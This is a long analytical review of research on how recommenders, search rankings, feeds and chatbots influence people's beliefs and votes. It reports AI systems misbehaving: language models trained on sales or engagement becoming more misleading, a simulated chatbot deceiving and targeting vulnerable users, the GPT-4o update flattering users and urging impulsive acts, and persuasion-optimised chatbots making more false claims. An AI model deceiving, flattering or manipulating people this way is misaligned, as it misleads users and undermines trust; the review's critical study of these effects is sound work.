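The evidence is mixed for the trade-off El and Zou describe between competitive success and good behaviour. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's best-known figures, a 4.9% gain in votes and a 22.3% rise in disinformation, appear together in its summary but come from different models trained in different ways. The gain was Llama's and the rise was Qwen's. The most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

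In one test, real people compared pairs of product descriptions by Llama and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This shows that training against a simulated audience can produce text that persuades a real one. If only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, they could have added little more than one percentage point even if they had won every comparison. Most of the advantage must therefore have come from something other than deception, unless the automated check missed many misleading claims.

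### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in a product with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a reward, added in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to its explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that several training changes had combined to cause the problem, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse. We therefore can't tell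 from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem much as the benchmarks did in the simulated experiments. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users in live comparisons rated the new version well and the company released it. Training had increased users' approval, so favourable ratings were poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

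Compared with a simulation, this is stronger evidence that training on real approval can produce behaviour nobody wanted. It is weaker evidence of influence, because OpenAI's account describes what the model said, not what people then believed or did. It also does not show that the model singled out vulnerable users, as the simulated chatbot did.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where people eventually regret trusting a flatterer, as with the misleading headline. But someone who comes to rely on constant reassurance may remain satisfied for years, and in that case weighting long-term satisfaction more heavily could strengthen the incentive to flatter that OpenAI wants to remove.

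### How far ahead deployed systems look

According to the 2022 study, recommenders have traditionally been designed to optimise for short-term responses, but training them for long-term engagement is a growing trend. The danger that comes from planning could therefore become more relevant to the feeds people use. Notification policies at Facebook and LinkedIn are already optimised for more than the next response. Carroll and colleagues report in the 2024 paper that YouTube also explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait.

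These cases weaken the objection, but they don't confirm the fear. A notification policy has far less opportunity to change what someone likes than a feed that selects political news. LinkedIn's policy also made its gains while sending fewer notifications, probably because it learned to stop annoying people, much as a planner learns to avoid misleading headlines.

Short-sightedness also protects against such influence less than the sceptic assumes. An algorithm can learn to favour provocative items from averages alone, and a company can select for long-term influence when it chooses between versions of an algorithm. The simulated chatbot learned to deceive with a horizon of only one or two turns.

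The reliance on simulated users is the more serious weakness. A simulation can't show whether real people change as its users do; that requires experiments on live feeds. Company results like those LinkedIn published don't show this either, because they measure visits, which could increase by the same amount whether a feed made people angrier or wasted less of their time.

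## Search rankings, social feeds and elections

Experiments on how algorithms influence real people's politics have used material ranging from photographs of invented candidates to the live feeds of Facebook and X. In the laboratory, the experimenters decided what people saw. In most of the field studies, researchers switched a platform's algorithm on or off, or altered its output, after it had already learned from its users. None of the experiments below trained an algorithm to change anyone's vote.

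### Invented candidates and a sham algorithm

In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) tested whether people would follow voting advice from a fake algorithm. Participants answered dummy personality questions and received a vague report that was the same for everyone. They rated its accuracy at 6.7 out of 9 on average, so most had some reason to trust the recommendations that followed. They then saw photographs of eight fictitious politicians for two seconds each and rated their willingness to vote for each one.

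In the first experiment, with 441 people, half the participants saw a badge reading "+90% compatibility" on four of the eight photographs. They were more willing to vote for those four candidates, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.56). People who saw no badges showed no preference. The second experiment, with 218 people, used a covert method based on the fact that familiarity tends to make faces more appealing. Participants saw each target candidate four times before the rating. The targets then scored 4.45 out of 9 and the others 4.34, a difference that was not statistically significant.

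Two further experiments added a dating site, where people rated how willing they were to message someone. The covert method now used five repetitions.

| Experiment | Decision | People | Effect of badge (d) | Effect of repetition (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voting | 441 | 0.56* | not tested |
| 2 | Voting | 218 | not tested | 0.11 |
| 3 | Dating | 280 | 0.24 | 0.24* |
| 4 | Voting | 202 | 0.49* | 0.26 |
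| 4 | Dating | 198 | 0.21 | 0.41* |

\* statistically significant

Agudo and Matute conclude that open recommendations work in politics and covert ones in dating. The effect sizes support this less well than the significance tests do. In the third experiment, on dating, the badge and the repetition had the same estimated effect, but only the effect of repetition was significant. In the fourth, repetition affected voting slightly more than it had affected dating in the third, yet only the dating result counts as a success. The main evidence for a difference between the two settings is one statistical interaction in the fourth experiment (P = 0.018). The badge's effect on voting is better supported because it appeared twice, with different photographs and in different languages.

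That effect may not depend on trust in algorithms. No group saw the same badge credited to a human expert, or with no explanation at all, so an eye-catching label might have had the same effect. The participants also had no information about the candidates except a face. Agudo and Matute left out party labels because these would probably have dominated the choice. They still argue that a more sophisticated algorithm could "surely" have a much stronger influence in daily life, but real voters know far more about the candidates than the participants did.

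### Biased search rankings

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of search results affects whom people say they would vote for. Participants read short descriptions of two candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a ranking that put pages favouring one candidate at the top, a ranking that favoured the other, or a balanced one. All three rankings contained the same pages, so only the order differed. The researchers fixed each order beforehand, and no algorithm learned or adapted.

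*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, summarises the 2015 work as five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. It reports that biased search results shifted the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. The upper figure comes from particular demographic groups.

These percentages are the group's measure of "vote manipulation power", the relative increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, an ordinary biased ranking shown to 208 people produced a figure of 44.1%. If half of them had preferred the favoured candidate at the start, that would mean a rise from 50% to 72%, or 22 percentage points. Participants spent about four minutes searching and opened about four results. Their ratings of the favoured candidate hardly changed (7.10 to 6.90), while their ratings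 of the other candidate fell from 7.07 to 4.42. The ranking therefore seems to have worked mainly by putting criticism of the other candidate near the top.

*Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* cites more than a dozen full or partial replications that support the basic finding, although many of the experiments come from Epstein's own group. The same paper reports that noticing the bias gave people little protection. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted further on average than the rest. But these people were not a random sample. They may have noticed the bias because they read more of the slanted pages, which would also explain their larger shift.

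A better test is to assign warnings at random, as *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues, 2017) did. The shift was 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% with a notice that the ranking was biased and 13.8% with a more detailed notice. Only a ranking that alternated between the two candidates removed the shift.

The effect may not be as large outside the laboratory. The American participants judged candidates in an Australian election, about whom most of them knew little. They had one source of information, with no campaign, friends or television to compete with it, and they answered straight after reading. If 10% of an electorate were undecided and evenly split, a shift of 44% among them would move 2.2% of the total vote and change the margin by 4.4 points. That would decide many elections, but it assumes that every undecided voter consults the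 biased ranking and learns nothing else before voting. Even a tenth of the effect could matter in a very close race, so the experiments justify auditing search engines, though they don't show that any search engine has ranked its results this way.

### A reminder to vote

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a study that Facebook ran on its users on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Most users saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked to say they had voted. Small comparison groups saw the message without the pictures or no message. The researchers checked a sample of users against public voting records, so they did not have to rely on what people claimed.

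The message with the pictures brought roughly 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends, according to figures cited by Agudo and Matute. The direct effect is about one extra voter for every thousand people who saw the message. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that a repeat during the 2012 presidential election again raised turnout significantly, although such messages usually have less effect in major elections, when many other campaigns are urging people to vote.

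People designed the message, and Facebook's software personalised it by filling in each user's own friends. The software did not try different pictures and learn which worked. The message did not favour a party, and extra voters on both sides largely cancel out, although Agudo and Matute say that numbers of this size could tilt any election.

To favor one side, a platform would have to show the message selectively. If Facebook had shown it only to one party's supporters, and they made up half its users, the same rates would give that party about 170,000 extra votes. Spread evenly over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, those votes would come to about 390 per district, enough to change only the closest contests. A platform that targeted those contests could have more effect with fewer messages. The experiment shows that this kind of influence is possible, but nothing in it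 suggests that Facebook did this.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Ten years after the turnout experiment, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of experiments on its feeds' learned, personalised ranking around the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment that replaced this ranking with reverse chronological order for a random half of consenting users. It had 23,391 participants on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

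The change had large effects on what people saw and did. They spent much less time on both platforms, where they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

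In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) left the ranking in place but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a random half of 23,377 users. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that about half of what Americans saw on Facebook came from such sources, and less than 15% from the other side. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had specified in advance, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

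A third experiment removed reshared posts from users' feeds. Fortune (2023) reports that users then saw far less news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes again did not change significantly. According to David Lazer, who worked on the studies, algorithms help by "making it easier for people to do what they’re inclined to do". This would explain why the feeds are popular and why they did not persuade users.

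#### The emergency measures

Meta was changing its algorithm while the experiments ran. Around the election it introduced 63 emergency measures, partly to make false claims of voter fraud less visible, which Guess and colleagues did not report in their paper. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Facebook data and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiments. They argue that the ordinary algorithm may therefore do less to limit misinformation than the study by Guess and colleagues implied.

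The study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been

(1 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.78

of the chronological feed's, which is a reduction of 22% instead of 40.9%. On that rough estimate, the emergency measures account for nearly half of the difference. The true proportion is probably smaller, because the experiment began on 24 September and the drop appeared only from 3 November. Bagchi and colleagues also used a different definition of untrustworthy sources, so the two percentages may not combine this neatly.

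Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The criticism is also weaker against their findings on attitudes. By reducing misinformation in the algorithmic feed, the measures would have widened the gap in misinformation between the two groups, which should have made any effect of misinformation on attitudes easier to detect. The researchers still detected none. But a ranking system that, for example, showed more provocative posts might have influenced people in ways this comparison missed.

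#### Removing untrustworthy sources

The emergency measures matter more for *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). For half of nearly 16,000 users, this experiment removed posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. Exposure to these sources in the targeted feeds fell by about 70% over three months. None of the ten outcomes, including belief in false claims and trust in the media, changed on either platform.

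In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, points out that the emergency measures had already reduced such posts for the comparison group. The experiment therefore tested removing more of them from feeds that already had unusually few. It removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and it missed misleading posts the fact-checkers had never flagged. These are good reasons not to conclude that misinformation is harmless, but they don't suggest that removing more of it would have changed people's minds.

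The experiments were also limited because participants had to volunteer and Meta controlled the measuring tools. The outside academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text of the 2026 paper, but according to Rizoiu, the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission".

### Switching X's algorithm on

Switching off a feed algorithm may not undo the effects it has already had on people who have used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm both on and off, without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks. Of these, 1,206 had previously used the chronological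 feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

The table shows the effect of each switch, compared with people who stayed where they were, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2* | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
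| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4* | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7* | +0.2 |

\* statistically significant

Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. The p-value reported for that estimate implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal of the 0.12 shift. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

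The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts were somewhat more common in the algorithmic feed (17.1%) than in the chronological one (14.6%), but liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both. News organisations produced 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists produced 27.3% and 21.5%. Attitudes seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, who were more open to conservative opinion.

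The accounts people follow may explain the one-way effect. Those who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and these follows remain when the algorithm is turned off. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This could also explain why attitudes did not change in Meta's experiment, which removed the algorithm for people who had already used it. Switching from the algorithm to a chronological feed on X also had no detectable political effect.

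The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news than the rest. The results held after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they accept that a trait such as a desire for control might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it. X in 2023 was also a different platform from Facebook in 2020, and its feed promoted different content.

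Of the experiments on feeds, this one comes closest to showing a deployed learning algorithm changing political opinions. X's algorithm was personalised, and the posts it showed had received far more likes, reposts and comments than those in the chronological feed, which is consistent with training for engagement. The political effect need not be strategic, because such training can favour provocative or activist posts without any political aim. The experiment also compared two complete feeds, so it can't show which part of the algorithm changed people's views, or whether personalisation mattered.

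### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reranked only one kind of content in X's feed. Their browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the reranking.

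The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with the first three as a baseline. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants, cutting their exposure by 91%. It added hostile posts for others, raising their exposure by 23%. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

Afterwards, people rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports that those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-run growth in hostility between American parties. Answers to questions placed in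 the feed also showed that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder, by about four to five points out of 100, but these emotional effects did not appear in the survey at the end.

Both intervals only just exclude zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts had an effect about as large as increasing their number by less than a quarter. The added posts may have been more extreme or more prominent than the existing ones, or the similarity may be chance. Still, the effects were in opposite directions, as expected. Three quarters of participants also did not notice that the extension had affected their feed, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

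X's algorithm, which had learned its ranking from users, supplied the posts, but the researchers wrote the rule for moving them. The rule was the same for everyone and didn't change when a person became angrier. The study therefore measures how much a feed's content can influence people, not whether a learning algorithm would find that content by itself. In an exploratory analysis, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An algorithm trained on engagement might therefore promote hostile posts only because it promotes political posts in general.

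### Large changes in the feed, small changes in opinion

A feed can change greatly while average opinion hardly moves, partly because people also get political information from television and family, and have decades of habit behind their views. Removing three posts in 250 alters little of what a person knows. The chronological-feed experiment made large changes, but they lasted only three months and came during a campaign that participants could hardly avoid hearing about elsewhere.

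Opinions on a current investigation or a foreign leader are easier to influence than party loyalty and dislike of the other party, which are old and stable in most people. This fits the X experiment, which changed opinions on current topics but not partisan feelings. Piccardi and colleagues did shift feelings towards the other party, but they did so by reranking specifically the posts most likely to affect those feelings.

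Averages can also hide effects on a few people. In 2020, about 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, these sources supplied around 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. If removing posts from these sources had shifted that 2.5% by a fifth of a standard deviation and nobody else, the average shift would have been 0.005 standard deviations, too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues examined the heaviest consumers separately and detected no effect, but their estimates for this group were less precise.

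Some effects of a feed also reach both groups in an experiment. If politicians write angrier speeches because angry posts do well, a volunteer with a chronological feed hears the same speeches as everyone else. Comparing the two groups can't reveal this effect, however large it is. The same applies to what friends and journalists pick up from their own feeds and pass on.

Whether these effects change who wins an election depends on how many votes change, in which direction and in which places, compared with the margin. A tiny effect can be decisive in a close race, and an experiment with tens of thousands of people can easily miss it. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that removed political adverts for six weeks before the 2020 election for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users. It found no detectable effect on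 turnout, among other outcomes. But if turnout was 70% and half of the Facebook users lost their adverts, a simple comparison of the two halves would have a margin of error of nearly one percentage point either way. The null result therefore doesn't rule out an effect several times larger than the direct effect of Facebook's 2010 reminder, which was a tenth of a point. A significant effect on opinion also doesn't establish that votes changed. In the X experiment, attitudes to Trump's legal troubles changed but party identification did not, and the researchers didn't measure votes.

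### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single figures, and he had campaigned largely on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

The court acted after the president declassified reports by Romania's intelligence services. The reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments of around $381,000 from one user to accounts that promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The services also alleged that TikTok had given him more visibility than his rivals by failing to label his videos as election material, and they compared the campaign to Russian operations in other countries.

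These allegations concern who posted, who paid and how TikTok applied its rules. The published reports do not estimate how many people changed their vote as a result. The allegations also describe people exploiting a learned recommender, rather than a recommender adopting a political strategy. If they are right, campaigners chose the candidate and the tactics, and TikTok's algorithm spread what seemed popular.

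In December 2024, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The videos described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and many commenters named Georgescu. The party acknowledged paying for a campaign but denied that it had meant to promote him. Snoop's report doesn't rule out Russian involvement elsewhere, but it means investigators can't attribute every suspicious surge to a foreign state.

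In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence, and noted that it is hard to prove that online campaigning altered a result. The European Commission had already opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, including those from its recommender system. A finding that TikTok breached its legal duties would not by itself show that its users voted differently.

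Measuring the TikTok campaign's effect on the vote would require knowing how Georgescu's voters would have voted without it, and no comparison group exists. He rose in the polls and on TikTok at about the same time, but popular candidates also attract views, and many Romanians had their own reasons to reject the established parties.

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so the campaign would have had to win him a very large number of supporters to account for his place in the run-off. But the second and third candidates were only about 2,700 votes apart, or 0.03% of all votes cast. If the campaign drew even slightly more voters from one of them than from the other, it could have decided who faced him.

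## Conversational AI and political opinion

Search rankings and feeds can only choose among pages and posts that other people have written. A chatbot writes its own arguments and, like the bandit adversary, is closed-loop, meaning it can adapt its next message to the person's response. If someone objects that a candidate would raise their taxes, the chatbot can reply about their taxes, whereas a slanted list of search results answers the objection only if one of the pages happens to discuss taxes.

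Three large sets of experiments have tested such conversations on political questions. People's stated opinions clearly changed, but it is harder to tell how much of the change came from the AI responding to each individual, or what would happen in a real campaign.

### Arguing for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Before and after the conversation, they marked their preference on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other, and said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

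The table shows how far apart the two groups ended up after adjusting for where they started. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot, although the samples include people who talked to other versions.

| Election | People | Gap in preference (points out of 100) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
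| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

The two chatbots moved people in opposite directions, so each produced only part of these gaps. In the United States, the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and Donald Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump chatbot.

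*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports larger-sounding figures, with about one person in 25 in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland switching to the chatbot's candidate. These figures probably count only people who did not already support that candidate. For example, the chatbot arguing for Mark Carney raised his share of support by 5.0 points, which is about one in 10 of the remaining participants if a little under half already backed him.

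Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances. Among 193 people without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued for "no". Most American voters, by contrast, had formed a view of Trump years earlier. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, likewise notes that effects on candidate preference are smaller and less consistent than effects on issues.

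### What conversation adds to a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by one of the models.

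A written message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. About two thirds of the effect therefore required no conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found that one-way messages changed attitudes, in three experiments with 4,829 people.

Some of the remaining third may come from the chatbot saying more, rather than from its answering objections. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so it could say much more than 200 words. Lin and colleagues tested a version that could respond to whatever people said but was told to avoid facts and evidence. The gap in preference fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Responding to what people say seems to have little effect without evidence.

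Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their experiments were smaller than the British ones and could have missed a three-point difference.

A cleaner test, like the one suggested for RaCaS, would give each new participant the replies the chatbot wrote for somebody else on the same issue. These would match a real conversation in length and number of facts but answer another person's objections. None of these studies made that comparison, so how much adaptation contributes remains uncertain, though a third of the total looks like a reasonable upper guess.

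### Selecting the most persuasive reply

In most of these conversations, the chatbot tried to persuade people because the researchers told it to. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained directly for persuasion, using a reward model, which scores possible replies.

They started with 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's mind, together with a measure of how far each person's opinion had moved. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that outcome from the conversation up to a given point. In a new conversation, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies at every turn (20 in the third experiment), the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. The person answered, and the procedure started again. In symbols, the chosen reply was

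y* = argmax_k f(h, y_k)

where h is the conversation so far, y_1, y_2 and so on are the candidate replies, and f is the predicted persuasive effect.

This is strategic influence in the full sense. The reward model serves the same purpose as the bandit adversary's learner model, but it has to extrapolate less because it was trained on data from people whom an AI was already trying to persuade. However, it can only choose among replies that the chatbot would have written anyway, whereas an adversary trained by trial and error can find moves that nobody has tried.

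The reward model added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 with two of the open Llama models. It raised the effect of the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of this size and run it on a laptop, without the safeguards of a commercial service.

With commercial models, the reward model added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose between. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If the candidates' effects were normally distributed and the reward model ranked them perfectly, the best of 12 would on average be 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, and the best of 20 would be 1.9 better. Halving the spread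 between candidates would therefore halve the gain, and generating more candidates would add only slightly to it.

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added a statistically insignificant 0.3 points. One possible reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, in which case the chatbot had little to learn from them.

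### Model size, prompts and training

Each method's gain is easier to judge alongside its baseline effect. Hackenburg and colleagues report most of these baselines in the accepted manuscript.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more training compute (fitted trend) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
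| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The researchers conclude that persuasive power is likely to grow more through training methods and prompts than through model size. Whether this holds depends on how much larger the models become. Their own trend predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.2 points, more than the reward model did.

The prompt result fits poorly with theories of persuasion. Telling the model to give people facts persuaded them more than telling it to use storytelling, moral reframing (appealing to their moral values) or deep canvassing (first drawing out their views at length). Moral reframing and deep canvassing also did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

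The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. This difference was larger than any gain in the table, and the researchers did not create it. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed in training between the two versions. Ordinary product development may therefore have increased persuasion several times as much as a reward model built for that purpose did in commercial models.

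### Why findings on personalisation differ

Personalisation has had small or uncertain effects in experiments, although many people fear that AI will use personal data to find each voter's weak spot. In the British experiments, researchers gave the chatbots in some conversations the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in later versions also their age, politics and other details. This added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point. In Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, removing personalisation reduced the gap between the two groups by 1.6 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9. Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found no clear advantage for messages tailored to the reader.

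Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seem to contradict this. In their online debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic personal facts about the person it was debating, but not reliably so without them. However, both results compare GPT-4 with humans, and isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing the same chatbot with and without the facts, as the British experiments did with far more people.

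There are also reasons to expect a small effect. A chatbot without a personal file still reads everything the person types, so the experiments measure only what the file adds. Someone who explains that they oppose a policy because of its cost has already given the chatbot the most useful information for persuading them. Salvi and colleagues point out that tailoring also requires different groups to respond differently to the same message, and other researchers have disputed that they do. If most people find the same evidence convincing, tailoring can add little.

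Personal data could still cause harm, for example by helping a campaign decide whom to contact. These experiments didn't test that because they assigned people at random.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the British conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less truthful. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

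The researchers then used their data to pick out the 500 conversations they predicted would have the largest effects. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbot made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (more than six) were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about one) were inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence by itself, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experimental conditions, inaccurate claims also added no persuasion beyond what the total number of claims explained. A chatbot that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of true ones. The reward model did not penalize false claims,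 since its score depended on changes of opinion and not on truth.

Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, and chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more of them, according to AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, attributes this to patterns in the models' training data.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

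| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

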